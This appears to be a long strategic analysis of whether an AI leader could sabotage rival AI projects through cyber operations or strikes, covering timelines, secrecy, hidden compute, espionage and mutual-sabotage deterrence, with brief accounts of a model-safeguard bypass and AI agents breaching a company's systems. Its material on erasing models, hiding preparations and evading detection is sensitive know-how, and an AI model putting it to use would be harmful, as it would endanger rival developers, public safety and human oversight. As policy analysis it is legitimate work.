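Suppose the rivals have 40 copies of their best models between them, and the leader has an independent 95% chance of finding and erasing each one. Its chance of erasing them all is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. With a 99% chance per copy, it would still fail about one time in three. If even one copy is stored offline, such as on a disk in a safe, the chance of erasing them all is zero because a cyber operation can't reach that copy.

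Erasing every copy of a model would not end the project, because the staff would still know how they made it. If they still had their data and code, they could train it again in about three months, the time Epoch AI allows for a large training run, and they might do better the second time.

Destroying hardware would delay a rival longer, but a cyber operation would have to destroy much of it to cause a long delay. If an operation wrecked one processor in nine, the share of centrifuges that Iran lost, a three-month training run on the rest would take about 11 days longer. If it wrecked half, the run would take an extra three months, or less if the rival could buy replacements. Physical strikes on data centres could do more damage, but they would risk starting a war.

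AI projects are easier targets than Natanz in one respect, because many of them use the same software. Linux, in which Mythos Preview also found serious flaws, runs most of the world's servers. Smeets noted in 2018 that a cyber operation can pick out targets across a whole country, such as every hospital that uses a particular system. A flaw in common software might likewise let a leader reach many data centres at once. This improves the odds of a simultaneous pause but does not affect the disk in the safe.

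The leader might gain more time by hiding its sabotage, as Stuxnet did, so that its rivals' training runs fail for no apparent reason. The rivals would keep losing time as long as they blamed bad luck or their own engineers. But this kind of sabotage only slows a project, and a rival weeks away from a dangerous system might finish it anyway.

To turn a pause into a lasting stop, the leader would have to keep attacking. A study of the war in Ukraine in Lawfare reaches a similar conclusion about cyber warfare generally. Defenders learn as a war goes on, so the effectiveness of single operations depends on keeping up a steady pace. If each operation takes P months to prepare and gains D months of delay, and the leader has k of them in preparation at staggered stages, it can hold its rivals in place only while

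k × D ≥ P.

With six months of preparation and two months of delay, the leader would need three operations in preparation at all times. AI could supply the labour for three or even thirty, but each would need new flaws and new access. After the first attack, the rivals would disconnect whatever they could, replace suspect equipment and check everything else, so later operations would take longer to prepare and cause shorter delays. A system far more capable than anything the defenders had might keep finding new ways in faster than they could close the old ones. Nothing observed in 2026 rules that out, but it would require a much bigger gap in ability than any developer has held so far.

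### Preparation time and delay gained

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 1 month | 6 months | 36 months |
| Delay gained | 1 week | 2 months | 12 months |

A month of preparation might be enough for an AI system well beyond Mythos Preview if the rivals shared a weakness, or for a state that had already spent years getting into their networks. The middle figure is based on the Ukrainian power grid example and assumes that AI would speed up the learning but not the wait for access. The high figure is for rivals with isolated systems and good security, where the leader would need agents on the inside. It is shorter than Stuxnet's five years because AI would still help with code and testing.

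The low estimate for the delay assumes that the rivals restore their systems from backups, which Ukraine's election commission managed in under a day. In the middle case, they spend a month checking their machines and another repeating lost work. OpenAI took 11 days to close one gap in its containment, so a month to check a whole company seems reasonable. The high case assumes that a rival loses every copy of its newest model and half its processors, so retraining takes six months instead of three. Before retraining, it spends three months securing its systems, and a second operation adds another three months to the delay.

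The two rows of the table do not match up column by column. If Maschmeyer is right about the trade-off, an operation the leader prepares in a month is likely to delay a rival by days or weeks, and a year's delay would take much longer to prepare. None of these delays applies to a rival project the leader has not found.

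## How long would a company or government take to decide?

A government would probably need about six months from the first serious warning to decide on a decisive act. It might need only a week if the evidence were overwhelming, or two years if its leaders did not yet believe AI could be so dangerous. A company's executives could decide within days, but no law allows a company to attack its rivals, so they would have to break the law or persuade a government to act.

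Deciding is a separate stage because a trusted system and a finished plan do not give anyone a reason or a right to use them. Somebody with authority has to believe that the AI can do what its developers claim and that a rival is close to building something catastrophic. They also have to accept the possible consequences, from prosecution to nuclear war. AI can draft options in minutes, but people have to read and debate them, and they would have good reason to be wary of advice from the system they were deciding whether to use.

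### Companies have no authority to attack

A chief executive would normally need the board's approval for anything this drastic. Boards can act quickly, but their decisions do not always hold. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, with almost no warning. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and within five days the company had agreed to take him back. Those directors had acted within their legal powers, whereas a board that voted to attack competitors would be asking its staff to commit crimes, and any employee who objected could easily expose the plan.

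Investors could lose their whole stake if the authorities found out. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware. Under Delaware law, directors who knowingly make a company break the law breach their duty to it, even if they expect the crime to be profitable.

American law forbids breaking into computers without authorisation and launching a military expedition from the United States against a country with which it is at peace. Agreeing to do either and taking one step towards it can amount to conspiracy, so executives could face prosecution before they had attacked anyone. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. The Constitution lets Congress license private attacks on foreign enemies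 through "letters of marque", but Congress last did so in the War of 1812, and a new licence would itself be a government decision.

A company that expected to be stronger than any government after the act might not care about prosecution. But until the act succeeds, the police can arrest its executives and cut off the power to its data centres.

Persuading a government can take much longer than persuading a board. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible. The economist Alexander Sachs could not deliver it until 11 October. Roosevelt agreed that action was needed, and his officials set up a committee with $6,000 for research. He did not approve an all-out effort until October 1941, after British scientists had concluded that a bomb would work.

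AI developers would have an easier task, because governments already test their models. But Beall (2025) argues in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that a cultural divide between Silicon Valley and Washington has left legislators unprepared for AGI. Relations can also be hostile. The Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026 (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026). A developer in that position would struggle to convince the same department to go to war based on the developer's own tests.

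### The American decisions of June 2026

The US government can act against an AI developer within a day when it has the legal power. On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Amazon had warned officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* reports that senior officials, including the treasury and commerce secretaries, first spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at the company who said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal letter arrived at about 5:30.

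The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

Officials could move this fast because Congress had already given them the power. According to Just Security, they most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows the Commerce Department to tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department often does this with chip exports to China, but it had never issued so broad an order. It could also act quickly because the company was American and would obey a letter, and because it could reverse the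 order if it turned out to be a mistake.

It may well have been one. Anthropic said the bypass was simple and that other available models were also vulnerable to it, while officials insisted it unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there was no real bypass and that the alarming instruction was just "fix this code". The government did not publish the order or its reasons at the time, so outsiders could not check who was right.

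The executive order of 2 June took longer, although compliance is voluntary. It asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Tom's Hardware reported that the draft had allowed 90 days for the review. After the signing, several departments had 60 days to work out the details. They reportedly finished in early August but did not publish the result, which the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls voluntary "in name only".

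The 30 days could give officials time to confirm that a new capability is real. But the access period is tied to a planned release, so if the developer kept its system in-house, the government might not know that the lead time had started.

A company with the government's backing could perhaps have its American rivals restrained as quickly as Anthropic was, although the June order did not stop Anthropic from training new models. Chinese developers do not have to obey the Commerce Department. Stopping them against their government's will would require sabotage or force, which would be a much more serious decision than issuing an order.

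### From warning to action

Governments have occasionally had to decide whether to use force against a developing threat. The times in the table start from the first strong evidence of the threat or, for Iraq, from its agreement to buy the reactor.

| Case | Starting point | Decision | Action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missiles in Cuba | 15 October 1962 | 21 October 1962 | 24 October 1962 | 9 days |
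| Israeli strike on a Syrian reactor | March 2007 | 5 September 2007 | 6 September 2007 | 6 months |
| Raid on Osama bin Laden | August 2010 | 29 April 2011 | 2 May 2011 | 8 months |
| Israeli strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor | November 1975 | October 1980 | 7 June 1981 | 5½ years |

President Kennedy decided quickly over Cuba because he had clear photographs, forces nearby and a deadline, since the missiles would soon be ready to fire. But the head of the CIA had suspected since August that the Soviet Union would send them. American spy planes did not photograph the relevant part of the island for over a month, partly because officials feared losing one. Kennedy also chose a milder response than the air strike many of his advisers first favoured. The general who would have led the strike could not promise to destroy every missile, and Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. His brother Robert later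 wrote that they would probably have chosen very differently if forced to decide in 24 hours.

In bin Laden's case the evidence never became conclusive. The CIA watched the compound in Pakistan for months without getting a clear picture of him, and estimates of the chance that he was there ranged from about 40% to 95%. President Obama held his first formal meeting on the options in mid-March and gave the order six weeks later. The raiders rehearsed during those weeks.

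Israel and the United States reached opposite conclusions about whether to bomb a Syrian reactor, from much the same evidence. Israeli agents obtained photographs from inside the reactor in March 2007, and Israel asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. He refused in July because American intelligence agencies were sure that the building was a reactor but had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. Israel, which felt more directly threatened, bombed it alone.

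Osirak took longest because Israel had time to try other methods, including diplomacy with France, which was supplying the reactor. Prime Minister Menachem Begin's cabinet was also divided and approved the strike by only ten votes to six. Begin then postponed it several times, once when the pilots were almost ready to take off. The prospect that Iraq would fuel the reactor finally forced the decision, because bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material.

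These intervals probably understate how long a government would take to make a similar decision about AI. They come only from cases in which leaders acted, and leave out those in which leaders argued until it was too late, as American officials did about attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. The leaders in the table also knew what a missile or a reactor could do, whereas a photograph of a data centre can't show how capable the model inside is or whether it is aligned.

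Only the Cuban case involved a nuclear-armed opponent, and in that case the president decided against a strike. The legal case for attacking an AI project would also be weaker. International law permits force in self-defence against an armed attack, and many governments extend this to an attack that is about to happen, but few lawyers would count a training run as either. An American president can order a limited strike without asking Congress first, so the law might not delay him much, but it could easily delay allies whose bases or intelligence he needed.

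### Preparing to decide about China

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the US government to begin this work now. In its *Superpowers and AGI* (27 August 2026), the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes recommends a scenario exercise in which officials would work out when and how they could keep China from building AGI. He also wants the government to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading models, and to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. At an event a week later, he said the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should work out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures.

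Stokes is mainly concerned with a United States that has fallen behind, whereas a decisive act assumes that it leads, but a leader would need much the same intelligence about how close its rivals were. He warns that AGI's arrival may be "neither discrete nor observable", in which case a president would have no single event to show that it was time to decide. He also admits that American intelligence agencies have not been organised for technological espionage for decades, so the evidence could be slow to arrive.

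Stokes's options include cyberattacks and bombing data centres. He writes that sabotage by cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). He calls military strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to a French article on the report, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*.

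Wilkins mocks the proposal and unfairly objects that Stokes treats AGI as inevitable. Stokes only supposes, for the sake of argument, that AGI is near. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, has a better objection. He says it would be extremely reckless to bomb data centres over how China might use them in future, and warns of a war between two nuclear powers. The Chinese-language news site 华侨网, in *"鲁莽至极"，美智库竟提议"军事打击"中国数据中心* (2026), reports his criticism and adds that even discussing such strikes in public poisons the atmosphere.

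Hartung's point counts more against carrying out a strike than against studying one, since an honest exercise might well conclude that no president should order a strike. The complaint about public discussion is harder to dismiss, because it resembles Critch's argument that rivals who learn of such a plan will race harder, and China's government could read the CNAS report the day it came out.

Exercises at least let officials practise. The research organisation RAND has run several in which participants play the president's senior security advisers during an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one of them. A government whose officials had already argued through the options would have a head start of some weeks in a real crisis.

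### Authorising action in advance

A government could save more time by authorising a named official in advance to take certain steps if certain conditions arise. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower allowed some commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from Washington. In 2018 President Trump let the defence secretary approve some cyber operations that had previously needed a review by several agencies. The law behind the order to Anthropic was also an advance authorisation, although Congress almost certainly did not have chatbots in mind when it passed the law.

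Officials could act on a false alarm. Suppose intelligence agencies investigate 100 suspicious projects, ten of which are about to produce a catastrophic system. Their test detects nine of the ten but also raises the alarm for nine of the 90 harmless projects. If officials attacked after every alarm, half the attacks would be mistakes. A second, independent check of the same quality would reduce the mistakes to one in ten attacks, but it would also wrongly clear roughly one of the nine dangerous projects.

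Deliberation is useful partly because it leaves time to check a warning against a second source. On 9 November 1979, American warning computers displayed a massive Soviet missile attack because somebody had loaded a training scenario. Officers checked radar and satellite data, found no missiles and stood the forces down within minutes. Checking a warning about a rival's AI project would take far longer, and the second source might depend on the first.

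An authorisation can also go out of date. In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American forces used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so outsiders cannot say what part the AI played. If the intelligence was outdated, a list of rival data centres that officials approved months before an attack could be outdated too, with or without AI.

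*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the country's AI industry more resilient instead, drawing on ideas that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A government that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough can wait for better evidence before it responds. This is sensible if the main danger is a rival's power, but resilience wouldn't help if, as Yudkowsky thinks, nobody would survive a misaligned superintelligence.

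Advance authorisation is safest for steps the government can undo, such as gathering intelligence, positioning forces or suspending a domestic company's model. Anthropic got its model back after 19 days. Nobody can undo an air strike on Chinese territory, so the president should still give the final order for one, even though that takes longer.

### Low, middle and high estimates

Much of the decision can overlap with the earlier stages. Officials can learn about the technology, settle the legal questions and argue over the options while the developer is still aligning its system. But they cannot responsibly give final approval until they have seen the results of validation. If D₁ is the time for the groundwork and D₂ the time for final approval, the required lead with overlapping stages becomes

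max(A + V, B, D₁) + D₂ + E.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundwork (D₁) | 6 days | 5 months | 17 months |
| Final approval (D₂) | 1 day | 1 month | 7 months |
| Total | 1 week | 6 months | 24 months |

The low total is roughly the time Kennedy took to decide what to do about Cuba, and its last day is as hurried as the one before the order to Anthropic. This total assumes unmistakable evidence and an existing plan. The middle total matches the Syrian case, though its final month is slightly shorter than Obama's six weeks of formal meetings. The high total is the two years Roosevelt took to commit to the atomic bomb, and it includes a final delay as long as the one between the Israeli cabinet's vote on Osirak and the strike.

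If alignment and validation take a year and the developer tells the government early enough, the five months of groundwork can happen during that year, and only the final month adds to the lead time required. If the developer kept its system secret until it was ready, all six months would be added. The government might also refuse, as Bush did over Syria, and a longer lead would then help only if it gave the developer time to change the government's mind.

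## Could the preparations be hidden for long enough?

The leader could probably hide preparations for a cyber operation for about a year, which is long enough to finish them. It could hide a military build-up for perhaps two months and a programme of new factories for perhaps six, but the factories would take years to produce enough. AI developers have a poor record of keeping secrets, and stricter secrecy would slow their work on alignment.

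### What a rival can do once it knows

A rival that discovers the preparations can race to finish its system sooner by dropping its own safety checks, which shortens the lead. It can copy its models to more places, spread its chips over more sites, disconnect its networks and guard its buildings, so that it takes longer to stop. It can also attack the leader first, which ends the attempt if the attack succeeds.

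Suppose the leader needs P months to finish, counting from the first day a good spy could notice something. The preparations stay secret for s months, and the rival then needs r months to respond effectively. The leader finishes in time only if

P ≤ s + r.

If a cyber operation needs six months, stays secret for four, and the rival takes one month to disconnect its networks, the leader finishes a month too late. A government deciding whether to go to war would respond more slowly, perhaps taking six months. Even then, a 48-month robot programme that stayed secret for a year would finish 30 months too late.

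Long preparations are also harder to hide. If, for example, a rival has a 5% chance of discovering them each month, the chance that they stay secret is 74% over six months, 54% over a year and 9% over four years. Any steady risk adds up in the same way. One drawback of preparing before the lead time starts is therefore that spies have longer to find the work.

### What gives preparations away

Large data centres are hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably detect those that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 Nvidia H100 processors. A centre that size needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. A 1-megawatt centre can use the same chillers as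 a hospital, and a 100-kilowatt centre fits in a 12-metre container. Electricity records help less, because a steady 10-megawatt load could also belong to a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine.

A determined government could build a data center underground. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts, which a reactor like those on some aircraft carriers could supply off the grid. Mines and caverns would be better sites than the seabed, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), because large training runs need constant hands-on maintenance. An underwater site would also need pressure vessels, which few manufacturers make, and cable-laying ships, which outsiders can track.

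A leading AI developer has to hide what it is using its data centres for, but not the data centres themselves, which everybody expects it to have. Satellites can't show whether processors are being used to serve customers or to plan an attack, though a spy might learn more. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how a hostile state could recruit staff at every level, tamper with hardware, and measure a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions to learn about the models inside. If the leader took many processors away from paying customers, its rivals could also learn something from the slower service.

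Chip purchases leave paperwork. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records to find 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes had bought, and used trade data to find 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought far more into China by the end of 2025, the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. If the central estimate is right, more than half of the smuggled computing power left no public trace, although intelligence agencies may know of some of it.

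The people working on a project can reveal it even when its buildings do not. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected that the United States was working on a bomb because American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. A rival today could notice that well-known alignment or security researchers had gone quiet, or that a company was hiring people with military clearances.

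How much each sign reveals depends on the route the leader takes:

| Sign | Software only | Existing military force | New physical means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power use | Little beyond normal AI work | Little | Large, except for a small laboratory |
| Chip purchases | Few, unless the leader expands | Few | Many, to run robots |
| Construction | Little | Some, at forward bases | Factories that satellites can see |
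| Staff movements | A few specialists | Crews, ships and aircraft | Thousands of new workers |
| Intercepted communications | Traces left in rivals' networks | Orders, and talks with allies | Contracts with suppliers |
| Insiders | Dozens or hundreds | Thousands | Thousands |

The software route is the easiest to hide before the operation starts. Its main risk is that the rival's defenders, who will increasingly have AI to help them, find the intruders in their network. Existing forces are already in place and partly secret, but moving them is conspicuous. A small nanotechnology laboratory would look like any other biology laboratory. A robot-run industry would be visible from orbit, but the leader could pass it off as an ordinary business if its factories had commercial customers.

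### How much computing power could stay hidden?

Hidden computing power matters to the leader mainly because a rival may have some. A project the leader hasn't found may be further ahead than the visible ones, and it would survive a decisive act aimed only at those.

Koopmanschap and Barten set a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster by estimating how many chips could not be traced to an owner. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the other 4.5 million, but that would still leave about a million. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately concealed site with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper figure would be difficult to hide.

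A lower estimate comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Its "Plan A" is an agreement under which the United States and China inspect each other's data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the scenario, the project's forecasters think the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 of today's chips, a third of the other estimate. A lower figure is to be expected, because the scenario's inspectors can use the manufacturers' customer records.

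The forecasters calculate that a project limited to the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. They estimate that such a project has a less than 10% chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win, according to a reader who quotes them in a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. The reader objects that a government might cheat anyway, since the agreement would slow the Americans even if the secret project failed.

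A leader planning a decisive act would have little reason to be reassured by that decade. The leader would be acting without an agreement, so nobody would be inspecting the rival's data centres or counting its chips. And a hidden project that stole the leader's model would not have to train its own. Binder uses an estimate that 300,000 current processors do about as much computing as a million human brains, so the project could run a great many copies of the stolen model.

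Ordinary phones and computers are a smaller worry. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports an estimate from Plan A that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could enlist in secret. The largest training run so far across scattered machines reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips rather than ordinary devices.

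### Can AI developers keep a secret?

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, gives the most alarming account of security at American AI companies. The brothers, whose firm, Gladstone AI, advises the US government, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including former intelligence officers and staff at the leading AI companies. They concluded that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated all of those companies. One researcher told them of a running joke that his employer was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on everything it did.

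The report also says that Beijing may at times know more than Washington about OpenAI's most advanced work, because American agencies do not spy on American companies. An American company planning a decisive act could therefore keep the plan hidden from its own government but not from Beijing. This is less likely than it was in 2025, because the US government now tests leading models, though it still sees mainly what developers choose to show it.

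National security professionals told Harris and Harris that a lead might end when China notices that an American company is close to superintelligence, steals what it needs to reproduce the work, and quietly sabotages the company while Chinese developers finish the job. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes the report's claim that a $20,000 attack could shut down a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. The shutdown would last that long because many critical parts come mostly from China and have waiting lists of several years. A Chinese rival could get replacement parts first, so an American leader would be more exposed to sabotage.

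Much of this rests on anonymous interviews and redacted technical details, so outsiders cannot check it. OpenAI told Perrigo that the claims appeared outdated. But Greg Allen of CSIS agreed that Chinese intelligence services outmatch the people defending American AI companies. He pointed out that criminal gangs far less capable than those services had already broken into Nvidia.

A plan might leak even if the model weights stay safe. On 9 October 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used, as TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. But executives planning a decisive act would discuss it in a room like that one.

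In the other case, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in less than 12 hours. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) says the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, and Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. Even by Anthropic's account, outsiders got into systems it had meant to keep closed.

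A plan is harder to protect than model weights, because a developer can keep weights on a few closely watched machines, but a plan is in the messages, diaries and memories of everyone who works on it. Suppose each of 1,000 people has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the plan in a given year. The chance that nobody leaks it that year is 37%. With 100 people it is 90%, so the leader has a strong reason to tell as few people as possible.

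### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, expect rivals to respond to such a discovery with sabotage. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

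"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence expects the rival either to dominate it or to lose control of the system and destroy everyone. Sabotaging the rival would harm it less than either outcome. The state would start with covert sabotage and could move on to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally attacks on unrelated targets. Since every state knows this, none dares make a bid for dominance. A decisive act is such a bid, so if the argument is right, the leader would come under attack soon after its rivals found out about its preparations.

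The leader could insist that it only wanted to prevent a catastrophe, but its rivals would have no reason to believe it. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, which defends MAIM, says that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

Critics doubt that states could recognise the moment to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. Hendrycks has proposed a red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research, which he expects to last months and be visible to rivals. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) replies that this is about as late as a state could react, and that AI takes over research gradually. Between March and October 2026, for instance,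 OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks of a few hours, and no single day stood out as the time to intervene.

MIRI also finds the plan circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections a state can't tell when to carry out the threat.

A leader might welcome this confusion, because it could finish its preparations while its rivals were still arguing about what they had seen. But a rival that cannot tell ordinary research from preparation for an attack might also strike a leader that had no such plans.

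The threat may not be believable either. If a saboteur corrupts a training run, the developer can restore the last good copy. MIRI's analyst has watched several exercises in which the American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides slowed down, but neither stopped. Wildeford and Delaney add that the attacker must fear retaliation. The 2018 US nuclear strategy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

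This objection applies to the leader too. If sabotage only delays a well-run project, the leader can survive its rivals' attacks, but its own attack would only delay the rivals. It can expect to do better only if its AI is much more capable than theirs.

Escalation is the most serious objection. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that if AI projects become good at resisting hackers and saboteurs, missiles will be the only threat left. A state might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed that a rival was training its best system there, and this mistake is easier to make if the rival has begun hiding its work. They also expect this kind of deterrence to be temporary, since better algorithms and hardware will eventually let projects do without large data centres.

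These criticisms count more against MAIM as a way to secure lasting peace than against its prediction that rivals will try to interfere. A government that thinks it is about to lose its independence may attempt sabotage even with only a modest chance of success. The leader should therefore expect interference once its preparations become known, even if it isn't enough to stop them.

### What secrecy costs

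The usual way to keep a large project secret is to divide it into compartments, so that each person knows only one part. Compartments make alignment harder, because a fault may lie in how the parts work together. In Soares's example, a system stops thinking because one component has come to rely on hypothetical questions about geopolitics that another component generates. If different teams worked on the two components and could not talk to each other, they might never find the cause.

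Vetting removes people the project needs. Harris and Harris say that a large fraction of the researchers at leading American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that China also pressures American citizens with family or money there. A project that excluded all of them would lose many experts, most of whom have presumably done nothing wrong. Those who remained might wait months for a security clearance.

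Isolated networks cut researchers off from outside software and colleagues. The project might also need a new data centre, since Edouard Harris doubts that many existing sites could ever be made secure enough. A very large one takes at least a year to build, which is longer than today's leads. The leader therefore has to pay for most of its security before it knows whether it will have a lead.

The loss of outside checks may matter more than the delay. Anthropic had let outsiders see unpublished evidence, which allowed METR to conclude that the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that publishing more would help the wider scientific community work on alignment and security, and notes that OpenAI described in detail how it built GPT-3 as recently as 2020. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be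 nice* goes much further and favors opening up all AI research, so that people could find out what was dangerous and stop doing it.

A secret project can replace some of these checks. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a government project report at regular intervals and whenever a system shows a worrying capability, and that staff have formal ways to dissent and strong whistleblower protections. These precautions are sensible, but each increases the number of people who know about the project's problems, and a whistleblower may decide to tell the public.

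Compartments could lengthen the timetable moderately. The middle estimate for alignment and validation is 12 months, including four two-month rounds. If compartments made each round 25% longer, the total would rise to 14 months. The leader could cut this to 11 by cancelling the three-month outside review, but it would then rely entirely on its own staff, who have the strongest motives to believe that the system is safe. Giving a few outside reviewers security clearances would be better, provided the leader did so before its lead time started.

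### Low, middle and high estimates

These are estimates of how long a capable rival would take to notice the preparations and understand their purpose.

| Preparations | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operation | 1 month | 12 months | 48 months |
| Build-up of existing forces | 1 week | 2 months | 8 months |
| Large new factories | 1 month | 6 months | 24 months |
| Small secret laboratory | 3 months | 24 months | 72 months |

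The high figure for how long preparations for a cyber operation could stay hidden is the time from the first plans for Stuxnet to its discovery. The middle figure is shorter than the 19 months that hackers spent preparing the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, because defenders now have AI to search their networks. In the low case, an insider reveals the preparations within weeks.

For existing forces, the middle figure is the time between the CIA director's first suspicions about Cuba in August 1962 and the photographs that confirmed them. The high figure comes from the raid on Osama bin Laden, which needed only a small force. A rival could see new factories within weeks, but might take them for an ordinary business for up to two years. The high figure for a laboratory is based on the reactor that Syria began building in about 2001 and Israel identified in 2007. The other laboratory figures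 and the middle figure for factories are guesses.

A cyber operation needs six months of preparation, six months less than the middle estimate. The robot-run industry needs about 48 months, but a rival would work out its purpose after about six and would then have three and a half years to respond.

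## How long would the effect last, and what would enforcement take?

Destroying a rival's AI hardware would probably delay the rival by about two years if the attack also stopped the supply of new chips, and by months if it did not. But making advanced AI safe could take from a few years to several decades. To get a longer delay, the leader would have to keep its rivals from rebuilding. It could probably do that for a decade or more only if the other major powers agreed to inspections.

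### How much delay is enough?

A decisive act succeeds only if it holds the rivals back until somebody knows how to build advanced AI safely. Let S be the time that safety work still needs on the day of the act, R the time the nearest rival would otherwise have taken to catch up, and D the delay gained. The act buys enough time only if

R + D ≥ S.

The leader will usually have used up most of its lead by the time it acts, so the delay it causes (D) has to cover nearly all the time that safety work still needs (S). If a leader with a seven-month lead takes six months to act, and safety work needs another five years, the act has to delay the rival by at least 59 months.

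S can be large even though the leader already trusts a system with one task, because developers still have to learn how to build far more capable AI that people can trust without limiting it to one task.

*AI 2040*, the scenario in which the United States and China inspect each other's data centres, is fairly optimistic about this. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, developers pause in the mid-2030s with systems about as able as the best human experts, keep them in guarded data centres and have them work on alignment. The plan allows roughly ten years for this work, although in the story people trust the results enough by 2040 to give AI control over nuclear weapons. If the systems then said they needed until 2100 to make superintelligence safe, people would be wise to wait.

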